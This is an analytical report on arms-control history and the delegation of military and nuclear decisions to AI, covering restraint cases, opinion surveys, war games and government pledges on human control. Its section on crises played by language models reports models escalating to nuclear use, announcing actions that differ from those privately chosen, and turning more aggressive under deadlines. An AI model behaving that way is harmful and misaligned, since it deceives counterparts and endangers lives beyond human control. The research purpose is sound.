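Space technology moved in the opposite direction. In 1967 states could ban nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections, because American intelligence was confident that it could recognize them. A decade later, a spacecraft able to dock with a satellite and repair it could also sabotage it. During talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to show that it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could disclose too much about American military and civilian satellites. Talks failed in three periods between 1978 and 1989.

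Civilian nuclear plants are also hard to distinguish from parts of a weapons programme, but they have few other uses, so an inspector at a reactor learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets for the Soviet Union, but they mentioned no wider danger to their defences.

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the category of technologies that are hardest to control, and call the obstacles insurmountable. They recommend limiting what states do with such technologies rather than what they possess, though other states may then detect a violation only after it has done harm.

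Their prediction for AI goes beyond their data. They excluded technologies that only improve or support other weapons, as most military AI does. Their categories mainly separate military from civilian equipment, but a limit on delegation requires distinguishing two ways of operating the same military equipment, such as a Patriot battery's two modes. Human control may therefore be harder to verify in air defence than their categories suggest. It may be easier to verify in nuclear command, which has few other uses.

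### Political change as an opening

Rivals sometimes reach agreements suddenly, even though technology changes slowly. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman attributes some of this suddenness to domestic politics. Using data on about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, Vaynman argues that states are more likely to reach one when political upheaval makes a rival harder to predict.

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose a state gains 5 from an agreement if its rival complies and loses 10 if the rival cheats unnoticed. Inspections lower the state's payoff by 1, but they reduce its total loss from cheating to 2.

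| Chance that the rival complies | Expected payoff without inspections | Expected payoff with inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −8.5 | −1.4 |
| 50% | −2.5 | 1 |
| 80% | 2 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 3.5 | 3.4 |

A state that completely distrusts its rival will refuse any deal. If a new leader in the rival country raises the chance of compliance from 10% to 50%, a deal with close inspection becomes worth the risk. Vaynman calls this "risking". States that trust each other can rely on an informal understanding when they are 90% confident of compliance, but if their confidence falls to 80%, they do better to add some monitoring. Vaynman calls this "hedging" and expects these states to choose light measures, such as exchanging reports. In both cases, the government does not need to believe that the other side has become friendly.

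The book's opening example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. That September, Reagan's advisers argued about how much inspection to demand because they disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's political troubles at home and had reason to wonder whether American policy would change too. Vaynman suggests that these doubts helped make the treaty possible. But Gorbachev had in fact changed Soviet policy, so it is hard to separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of better intentions.

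The collection also includes treaties that victors imposed on defeated states, such as Versailles, and these are poor examples of restraint. Upheaval can help start an agreement, but it can also end one, as happened to the treaty on missile defences when a new American president took office. Vaynman's argument implies that negotiators seeking limits on automation should work out inspection methods in advance, since a promising change of leadership may not last long.

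### Technologies that nobody finished

Collections of treaties leave out weapons that a state abandoned on its own. Matthijs Maas, who thinks people undercount restraint, has compiled about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment in the history of technology. His Verfassungsblog essay describes some of them, including a proposed American bomb with 670,000 times the power of the one dropped on Hiroshima, radioactive "death dust", and a scheme to keep American radio working by putting half a billion copper needles in orbit. The essay also covers civilian technologies such as electric cars, which Maas says lost their early share of the American market because buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine and wanted to go touring.

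Many of these technologies may have been bad purchases, and cancelling a bad purchase is not restraint. Early electric cars had heavy batteries and a short range, which explains their decline at least as well as ideas about masculinity do. It is also hard to think of a target that would have required the giant bomb.

Maas accepts that some cases were of this kind and that many need more research, but argues that others involved treaties, public pressure or fear of the risks. He worries that cases of restraint are undercounted because they leave few records, but so do failed projects, so including the missing cases might not make restraint look any more common. Restraint was easier in the past when a technology needed long development without profitable products along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Maas considers these conditions absent or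 weaker for AI.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* avoids much of the problem by looking only at strongly tempting technologies. Its first case studies cover geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. These are better tests of whether people will give up something valuable. However, none of them is a weapon, and a country that forgoes a medical trial does not usually become easier to attack.

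### How scholars choose and score the cases

The number of cases depends heavily on what counts as one. On his blog, The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly found only about 40 large-scale prohibitions of technologies in the past thousand years, counting official bans by a nation, religious group or culture. Maas counts four times as many because he includes delays and quiet cancellations. Neither total shows how often restraint happens, because that would require knowing how many technologies governments could have restrained but did not.

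Scholars also classify the same events differently. Scharre and Lamberth count American and Soviet restraint over anti-satellite weapons as a success without a formal agreement, because they judge success by how states behave. Vaynman and Volpe use the same rivalry as a leading example of failure, because they study agreements and the talks produced none. Maas lists a Japanese ban on firearms, while Scharre and Lamberth say that Japan never officially outlawed them. These choices are all defensible, but anyone combining the counts needs to know how each study classified its cases.

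Hindsight makes it harder to judge a weapon's military value. Watts explains states' acceptance of a ban on gas by its relative ineffectiveness, but armies stopped improving their gas tactics partly because of the ban. An analyst in 1916 might have rated gas as more effective. Watts also has to explain why states accepted bans on poison even though it had disrupted politics through assassination, and he suggests that it was less disruptive on the battlefield. This may be right, but such adjustments do more to fit a theory to past cases than to help it predict new ones.

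Watts acknowledges that politics, culture, timing and personalities may matter more than a weapon's traits, and that limits on a weapon's use may succeed where a ban would fail. He recommends weighing the traits against one another but gives no fixed weights, so two careful readers could agree on every trait and still make opposite predictions. Vaynman and Volpe reduce this problem with a published codebook, though they still have to judge which features matter most when they conflict.

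Some earlier cases also influenced later ones. Scharre and Lamberth think that the landmine ban probably made the later cluster-munitions ban possible, and that ancient rules against poison helped the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons. Counting these cases as separate successes exaggerates the amount of independent evidence.

### The criteria applied to three uses of AI

The criteria can help find where a proposed limit is weak, but the cases are too few and the scores too uncertain to estimate how likely restraint is for a new technology. The table rates three military uses of AI on Scharre and Lamberth's six criteria and on Vaynman and Volpe's idea of integration. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence so far.

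| Criterion | Nuclear launch by AI | Autonomous weapons against people | AI decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low if a state's forces and some leaders can survive an attack, otherwise higher | High, especially under jamming | High in most military work |
| Perceived horror | Very high | High | Low |
| Clarity | Fairly good: a person must order every launch | Poor: states disagree about definitions | Very poor: advice shades into decision |
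| Ability to comply | Good while forces can survive an attack | Poor if the enemy cuts communications | Poor once staffs depend on it |
| Verification | Very hard | Hard | Very hard |
| States needed | Nine nuclear-armed states | Dozens, and armed groups also matter | Almost every modern armed force |
| Range of uses | Narrow | Wide | Very wide |

A ban on nuclear launch by AI looks by far the most promising, and its main weakness is verification. Scharre and Lamberth expect that an adversary could not observe the role of AI in nuclear command. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states can safely allow inspections of technologies with few uses, but this argument fits power stations better than nuclear command, whose details are among a state's most dangerous secrets even though the system has a narrow use. A state could still accept the ban without inspections if, like the Soviet officers, it thought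 automatic launch too dangerous to itself.

Autonomous weapons that attack people provoke enough horror to support a campaign against them, but states find them useful and cannot agree on how to define them. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* describes drones that keep tracking and strike a target chosen by a person even after jamming cuts the link. A ban on "selecting targets without a human" might or might not cover these drones. Project Ploughshares also reports that more than a decade of talks in Geneva has produced no treaty and only fragile agreement on basic definitions. SIPRI's *Towards multilateral policy on autonomous weapon systems* (2025) finds that the UN convention under which those talks are held remains the leading forum, while other processes are gaining ground.

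Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, predicted that states were unlikely to agree on a specific treaty soon, mainly because they were uncertain how effective the weapons would be. The prediction was correct, but it is a weak test of the theory because arms control is rare, so "no treaty" is usually a safe guess. The reason has also changed, since states now have more evidence that some of these weapons work. By Watts's criteria, this should make the weapons even harder to ban.

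Scharre and Lamberth suggest drawing a clearer line by restricting something visible. States worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software. Inspectors could check this rule much more easily, but armies would also have to give up small armed drones that a person steers, which makes the ban less desirable to them. The 1987 missile treaty similarly banned missiles by range, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. Trabucco, a specialist in military law, considers AI weapons too diffuse to ban outright. The alternatives she describes are adapting the law of war, settling for policies short of a ban, or waiting for a catastrophe to create the political will.

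A general limit on decision support does badly on every criterion. It would have to distinguish harmless advice from advice that effectively makes the decision, and few people are horrified by software that sorts reports. The difficulty of limiting decision support also weakens the most promising ban, since AI could still shape the warning that leads a person to order a nuclear launch.

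## Surveys and war games on delegating force to machines

The horror a weapon provokes affects whether states will ban it, and researchers can use surveys to measure that horror and test how easily it weakens. In a survey experiment, randomly chosen groups read slightly different versions of the same story, so a difference in their answers probably comes from the detail that changed. War games put teams of players through an imagined crisis, and researchers now also run crises in which AI language models play the leaders. These methods can help show whether voters would hold a government back from automating military decisions, and whether the government would have reasons of its own to keep people in charge.

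### Public opposition and the news that a rival is ahead

The first polls found that most people opposed autonomous weapons. The political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans in 2013, and openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* reports that 55% opposed the weapons and 53% supported a campaign to ban them. Ipsos polled 18,795 people in 2018, and its *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports that only 22% favoured using them in war. Support was highest in India, at 50%.

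Campaigners argued that autonomous weapons offend the public conscience, a standard in the law of war where no treaty applies. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, Horowitz (2016) started from Carpenter's survey and argued that opposition weakens when people hear why the weapons might be necessary. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2015 online experiment in which 61% of Americans supported autonomous weapons that would protect US soldiers and work better than the alternatives. Support was 41% when the weapons were for attack and worked no better than the alternatives.

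In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected to using such answers to judge the public conscience. Her objection is reasonable, since a question that lists a weapon's advantages will win it some supporters. But governments also list the advantages when they want a weapon, so the prompted answers are probably better for predicting whether public opinion would restrain them.

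News about rivals has a similar effect. *Adopting AI* (2023) cites a 2018 American survey in which 30% supported developing AI for warfare, rising to 45% if adversaries were developing it too. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports a talk in which Horowitz went further, saying that moral qualms disappear once adversaries are already deploying the technology. The 2018 figures suggest that the qualms only shrink, since most respondents did not support developing AI for warfare even if adversaries were doing so.

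DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025), in *AI on the Battlefield?*, repeated the test with 2,500 Americans, now that people know AI better and the world looks less safe. Telling respondents that rivals were already developing lethal autonomous weapons raised support for developing them, but so did telling them that allies were. This suggests that fear is only part of the explanation, and perhaps people also find a weapon more acceptable once respectable countries have it.

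Competition made respondents more willing to build the weapons but did not change their support for international limits on AI in battle. These preferences would fit either the prisoner's dilemma, in which a state still wants to automate when its rival holds back, or the trust game, in which it does not. The early polls, which mentioned no rival, found majorities against the weapons, so the public's preferences look somewhat closer to the trust game. If so, voters would accept a limit while they believed the other side was keeping it, and would quickly abandon it if they stopped believing that.

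### Objections to killing by machine and fear of accidents

Some people think it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill anyone, however well it is engineered. Others worry that it will kill the wrong people, a concern that better engineering could resolve. Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue in *Morally opposed?* that the stability of a person's view depends on which of these objections they hold and how strong their moral conviction is.

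Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, tested which worry matters most. They gave each of 999 Americans one of five versions of a scenario. Depending on the version, it mentioned the risk of accidents, the problem of deciding who is responsible for mistakes, or the indignity of being killed by a machine. The risk of accidents moved opinion most. They found limited evidence that dignity mattered and none that responsibility did.

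*Mind over Metal*, a later experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, extended the work to Brazil, Germany and China as well as the United States. Earlier scenarios had often featured terrorists, whom people may be unusually willing to attack by any means. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports no significant difference between scenarios in which the enemy was a terrorist group and those in which it was an aggressive state. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected people similarly in all four countries, though overall support was higher in China.

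If the public opposes delegating force to machines mainly for fear of accidents, that opposition should fade as the machines improve, as should restraint based on the harm from accidents in the game models. The largest recent survey suggests that some opposition would remain. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026, *Beyond Killer Robots*) asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from reading satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system had the least support in every country. Respondents who thought machines should never make life-and-death decisions were noticeably less likely to accept it, but they were about as willing as other respondents to accept military AI overall.

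Even so, average support for the fully automatic system fell below the midpoint of the seven-point scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89. We can't tell how much of the apparently large change since the 2018 poll reflects a shift in opinion, because the two surveys asked different questions. Ipsos asked about using autonomous weapons in war, while Jungherr and colleagues described a defensive system, which people probably find easier to accept.

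The best predictor of support for military uses of AI was a belief that AI benefits society. Respondents who saw AI as risky were also slightly more supportive, which Jungherr and colleagues had not expected. These respondents may think their country cannot safely go without a dangerous technology, or they may simply think AI is important. A survey taken at one point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

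Other answers in the survey only weakly support the idea that fear of rivals drives opinion. People with more confidence in international rules were more supportive of military AI. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were also more supportive, but the difference between complete trust and complete distrust was only about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. The survey left out Ukraine, Israel and South Korea, where people have more immediate reasons to think about an enemy's weapons.

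The experiments provide better evidence of cause, and they show that competitive pressure weakens public opposition but does not eliminate it. They probably understate how much opposition would weaken in a real emergency, because reading that a rival has a weapon is much less alarming than facing one. Finland's parliament voted by a wide margin to leave the landmine ban once invasion seemed possible. But governments do not usually consult voters before changing the settings on a missile battery, so public opinion is more likely to affect treaties and well-known weapons than little-known software.

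### Cadets and members of Parliament

The people who would use these weapons may oppose them more than the public does. In *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*, Carpenter (2013) found that military personnel, veterans and their families were more opposed than other Americans, and that active-duty troops were the most opposed.

*What is Human in Judgment?* tested whether people resist a machine's advice when they have seconds to decide, which is different from opposing autonomous weapons in a poll. The experiment was run in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet looked at pictures of ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to identify each as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An algorithm or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadet could change the answer.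 Some cadets read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and others that testing was still under way. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

Cadets changed their answers slightly more than half as often as the civilian comparison group. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change an answer for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), but it made almost no difference whether the adviser was a person or a machine. How well the adviser had been tested made little difference to the civilians. The article concludes that cadets are less prone to automation bias and suggests that their training may explain this.

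The cadets may also have relied less on advice because they were better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly. The civilians identified 52%, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take a second opinion. The cadets also risked nothing worse than a wrong answer and received a small amount of course credit for completing the survey. A Patriot crew that believes a missile is coming towards it has a much stronger reason to accept what the screen shows.

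If the result does hold for officers in combat, it supports human control only conditionally. Officers who trust a machine according to how well engineers have tested it will resist a bad system but accept a good one. The article also cites earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with systems that were always highly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. Good test results could therefore make officers less likely to check the machine.

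Politicians may see a different use for automation, in making nuclear threats. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe their British experiments on such threats in *Delegating Destruction*. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and President Putin threatens to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacks the invading forces with missiles or aircraft. Half of the 800 people in the first experiment read that Putin would make the final decision. The other half read that a computer would launch automatically and that Western intelligence had confirmed the system was on.

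Respondents who read about the computer put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more likely to strongly oppose defying the threat (20% compared with 10.9%). Reading about the computer did not make people significantly more worried about Russia in general or more supportive of military spending, perhaps because any nuclear threat already worried them a great deal. Schwartz and Horowitz then removed the sentence saying that a computer would have the final say, and repeated the test with about 1,060 other members of the public and with 117 members of Parliament. The results were somewhat inconsistent across the three experiments.

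This is a weak self-interested reason to delegate, because between 42% and 47% of respondents in the first experiment still supported defying the threat. If NATO did attack, the computer would start a nuclear war that Putin might have preferred to avoid. Respondents were also told that the system was definitely on, but a real opponent might suspect that a person could still stop the launch, and would then have less reason to back down.

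### Crisis games with human players

War-game players argue with teammates for hours and face the results of their earlier moves, so their choices are more informative than questionnaire answers. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour, first in a mild crisis and then in a more serious one.

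The game randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. The team learned that hackers could get into its own nuclear command system, that it could hack the enemy's, that both were true, or that neither was. Many scholars had predicted that leaders who feared losing control of their weapons would rush to use them first.

The vulnerable teams did not show this urge, but they were more willing to pre-delegate launch authority or rely on automation to launch, believing this would fix the problem. Schneider and colleagues treat this as the second most serious danger in the game, after overconfidence among teams that could hack the enemy. That overconfidence led those teams to plan aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces.

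Like Perimeter, the players' solution gives leaders less reason to fire first, but it also raises the chance of an accidental launch. Automation also seems an odd defense against hackers, since an automatic launch system is another computer they can attack. Teams that pre-delegated launch authority kept a safeguard that teams relying on a machine gave up, because an officer could notice that an order looked strange.

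*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), published by the research organisation RAND, describes a game about machines below the nuclear level. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw the steering wheel out of the car. Wong and colleagues had good reason to recommend playing more scenarios, because one game can reveal a danger but can't show how often it would arise.

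In both games, players used automation when they felt vulnerable or wanted to look determined. This is evidence against expecting restraint in a crisis. But switching on a dangerous machine is easier for players than it would be for real leaders, because nobody dies if it misfires and no general has to explain the decision afterwards.

### Crises played by language models

Researchers can run many more crisis games with language models than with people, and the games show what might happen if a government relied on such a model. The first results came in 2024. Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries, and most escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options, and found that the models could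 be more aggressive than the experts. Those models are now obsolete, so the results are mainly useful as a baseline for later work.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, act as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an action and privately chose the one it would take, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and told only that model that it was an accident.

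| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war deliberately in one game. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from the simulated accidents, when the program pushed its already extreme actions to the maximum. Even when losing badly, the models never picked any of the eight options for making concessions and at most reduced the violence.

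GPT-5.2 played much more aggressively when games had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and won no games. With one, it used them in every game and won 75%. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint and did not predict the change. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different stories, which could have contributed to the change. But a government that tested the model only in slow crises would have badly misjudged how it would behave in a fast one.

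Some of the aggression probably came from the instructions, which made one country's leadership tolerant of risk and its rival a declining power, and from several scenarios in which whoever backed down faced disaster. Under the scoring rules, every game had a winner, even those that ended in all-out nuclear war. No real government would count that as winning, so the win rates are weak evidence of what a state would gain by putting a model in charge.

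A much larger test found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios written by international relations specialists, varying the wording and the country in the leading role. Half of the scenarios were crises in which the model chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers to the crisis questions. Nuclear threats were much more common. Together, nuclear threats and use made up between 8% of answers for ERNIE and 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

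GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, but the percentages are not directly comparable because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would add up to about 27% over a game. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the difference between answering one question and playing through a worsening conflict. Neither figure is the model's true tendency, but a real crisis would resemble the long game more than the single question.

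The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). Some of that difference may be sensible, since weaker states do rely more on early nuclear threats. When the prompt also said that the state's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, the rate rose significantly for three of the eight models, by up to 8.3 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues also cite work in which some models recommended a nuclear strike much less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

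The models' answers were often inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times with the options in a different order, and on average a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of the crisis questions, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

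### Whether this is a selfish reason not to delegate

Even a government that does not care about its enemy has reason to dislike these results. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one in five runs of the same question, and the government lets it act on its answer each time. Over ten similar crises, the chance of at least one nuclear threat would be about 89%, even if the leaders never wanted to make one. In the game with accidents, this unpredictability would raise the accident cost c, perhaps enough to make restraint the best choice whatever the rival does.

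None of the studies measures what a state would gain or lose by delegating, so they can't show that c is that large. To measure this, researchers would need to run a game between a country led by people and one led by a model, then compare the results with a game in which people led both. Payne matched models only against other models. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and officials might also disagree with one another on hard questions. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with experts, but a government that wanted to intimidate its neighbours might welcome a more aggressive adviser.

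A government could also make a model more predictable. Jensen and colleagues used a setting that leaves some randomness in the answers, but a military could choose one with less randomness, limit the model's options, or train it on the military's own doctrine. For launching missiles, a government could use fixed rules, as the designers of the Soviet trigger proposed, instead of a language model. Fixed rules give the same answer every time, but the main danger remains because they can still respond to a false alarm.

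The findings apply only to the model versions the researchers tested, and a government that replaced its model every few months would have to repeat its tests each time. That is a good reason for caution now, but it is less likely to keep governments cautious for decades, because a few years of reassuring tests could persuade them that the problem was over.

The self-interested case against delegation is also much stronger for launch decisions than for advice, because a leader can reject a bad recommendation. Advice still carries risks. Every model threatened nuclear force far more readily than it used it, and Jensen and colleagues worry that such advice could make these threats seem normal. A commander who sees one confident answer also cannot know that the model would have given a different one a minute later. Staff could ask the same question several times and show the commander all the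 answers, which would at least reveal any disagreement.

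## What governments have promised about human control

A government that cannot predict how its machines will behave has a self-interested reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly backed some form of human control. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. The seven states' statements vary widely in wording, and most would allow AI to do nearly everything except give the final order. Governments have agreed on much less for other weapons.

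### Controlling the launch and controlling the warning

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members, promising human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment", according to the Arms Control Association. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower statement, affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

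Suppose software combines satellite and radar data, reports with 95% confidence that missiles are on their way, and recommends one of three responses. The president has five minutes and orders the recommended response. This would satisfy the Biden-Xi statement, because a person made the decision. Under the 2022 pledge, people would also have to control the steps that produced the warning and the recommendation, since both were critical to informing the president. The false alarm of November 1979 arose in those earlier steps, and officers ended it by checking the satellites and radars directly.

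The 2022 pledge is still loose, because each government decides for itself which actions are critical and "involvement" could mean as little as one officer passing the software's report to another. US Strategic Command's use of AI to interpret data is consistent with the pledge if analysts check the software's conclusions and arguably a breach if they do not, but outsiders cannot tell from the text which is the case. In its defence AI strategy of June 2022, Britain promised human political control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", so the British government evidently sees no conflict between that control and the use of AI in those systems.

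Both formulas also leave open when a person has to decide. The automatic system that Belyakov wanted in 1985 would have launched by itself, but only after Soviet commanders had switched it on in a crisis. A government with such a system could argue that switching it on was the human decision. Launch on warning and pre-delegation are compatible with both formulas because a person still gives the order, even if that person is hurried or junior.

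The American promise has changed slightly since October 2022, when the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing those decisions. The new wording omits "all actions critical to", so one person somewhere in the warning process might now be enough, though the administration probably meant to reaffirm the earlier promise and the Arms Control Association treats the statement as a reaffirmation. It is also hard to say what "in the loop" means for analysis that informs a decision, because the Pentagon's 2012 definition concerned weapons that need an operator to choose and authorise specific targets.

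Congress adopted its own version in section 1638 of the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, which made it American policy that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use requires "positive human actions". That principle covers the steps between the president's order and the launch. It assumes that the president decides, and it does not cover the information behind the decision. Section 1638 is also only a statement of policy, whereas the 1987 law on missile defence forbids agencies from spending money on systems that break its rule.

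### The other nuclear-armed states

In its report to the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, Russia wrote that human judgement plays a decisive role in the nuclear field, with strict oversight by the country's highest military and political leaders. This is more specific than most other statements about whose judgement counts, but it describes what Russia says it does now and is not quite a promise about the future. The wording also allows machines a lesser role at any stage, including retaliation.

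Of these promises, China's arms control white paper of November 2025 covers the widest range of weapons but is among the vaguest. Under it, people must take "ultimate responsibility", and all relevant weapons must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". Even a fully automatic retaliatory strike would not be unauthorized if leaders had approved it in advance. The statement with Biden therefore remains China's clearest promise about nuclear use.

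India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". He did not say whether this covers moving or arming the weapons as well as firing them. Pakistan told the United Nations that it supports the principle of "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use and urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse it. On a strict reading, Pakistan was praising other governments' commitments without making its own, but it also endorsed a 2024 summit document that repeats the 2022 formula.

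| Statement | What people are to control | Does it reach warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on use | Yes, where a government considers them critical |
| US and China, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| China, 2025 | All relevant weapons | Unclear |
| India, 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons | Not stated |
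| US, 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Yes, but perhaps through a single person |
| Russia, 2026 | The nuclear field, through a "decisive role" for people | Unclear |
| Pakistan, comments to the UN | Decisions on nuclear use | No, though the summit document it endorsed does |

These governments probably mean what they have promised about the launch decision. Most of them have no obvious wish to hand it to a machine, and those with missile submarines can usually wait for a person to decide. But because the promises are easy to keep now, they are weak evidence of what governments would do under pressure, when keeping them would be harder. Even a signed treaty can be weak evidence of conduct, since the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while it was expanding its germ weapons programme.

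Governments' statements on human control help show which limits they would not accept. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and over the actions critical to informing and executing it. When Biden and Xi met two years later, they agreed only on human control over the decision itself. One of them may have wanted to remain free to use AI in warning and planning, or they may have settled on the simplest line available, as Schelling would have expected of two rivals.

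### How the same governments voted

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly tried to turn the separate promises into a common standard. Its *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines under which those systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and cites the Biden-Xi statement and the French and British pledge with approval.

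France, Britain, the United States and Russia voted against it. The votes below come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

| Resolution of 1 December 2025 | For | Against | Abstaining | Nuclear-armed states against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 | Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, US |
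| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, US |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, US |

According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), every nuclear weapon state either opposed the resolution on nuclear command or, like China, abstained.

A state could vote against the resolution without supporting automatic launch. The resolution covers the whole nuclear command system, including communications, while the Biden-Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It asks governments to explain how they put human control into practice and to inform international forums about it, which involves some of their most closely guarded secrets. It also opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, a view that nuclear-armed states seldom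 welcome. Britain and France did not oppose the two broader resolutions, so they probably objected more to outsiders setting nuclear policy than to limits on military AI. The votes still suggest that nuclear-armed states want to decide for themselves what their promises require.

The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) finds that the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference did not address AI and nuclear weapons, although several governments had mentioned human control in their reports to it. On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons under human control and warned against building AI into nuclear command. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted that meeting, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control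 of all weapons* (2026).

Those 75 countries gave up nothing by making the appeal, because their own treaty already forbids them to have nuclear weapons. The appeal may still strengthen the norm. Another 26 countries that have signed the treaty without ratifying it took part, and 46 came as observers. Well over half of the UN's members therefore attended, but the states that would have to change their behaviour did not.

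### What American forces have to do

The United States has the most detailed public rules on autonomous weapons outside the nuclear field. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, cite a Congressional Research Service analyst who explains that this does not mean manual control. A person who studies the surroundings and decides to deploy a weapon may have exercised enough judgment, even if the weapon then picks its targets alone.

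The directive allows autonomous weapons and regulates how the Pentagon acquires them. Three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development begins. The holders of two of those posts and one other senior official must approve it again before forces use it. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that protect bases and ships from missiles arriving too fast or in too great a number for people to handle one by one. A Patriot battery guarding an air base in automatic mode seems to qualify for this exemption.

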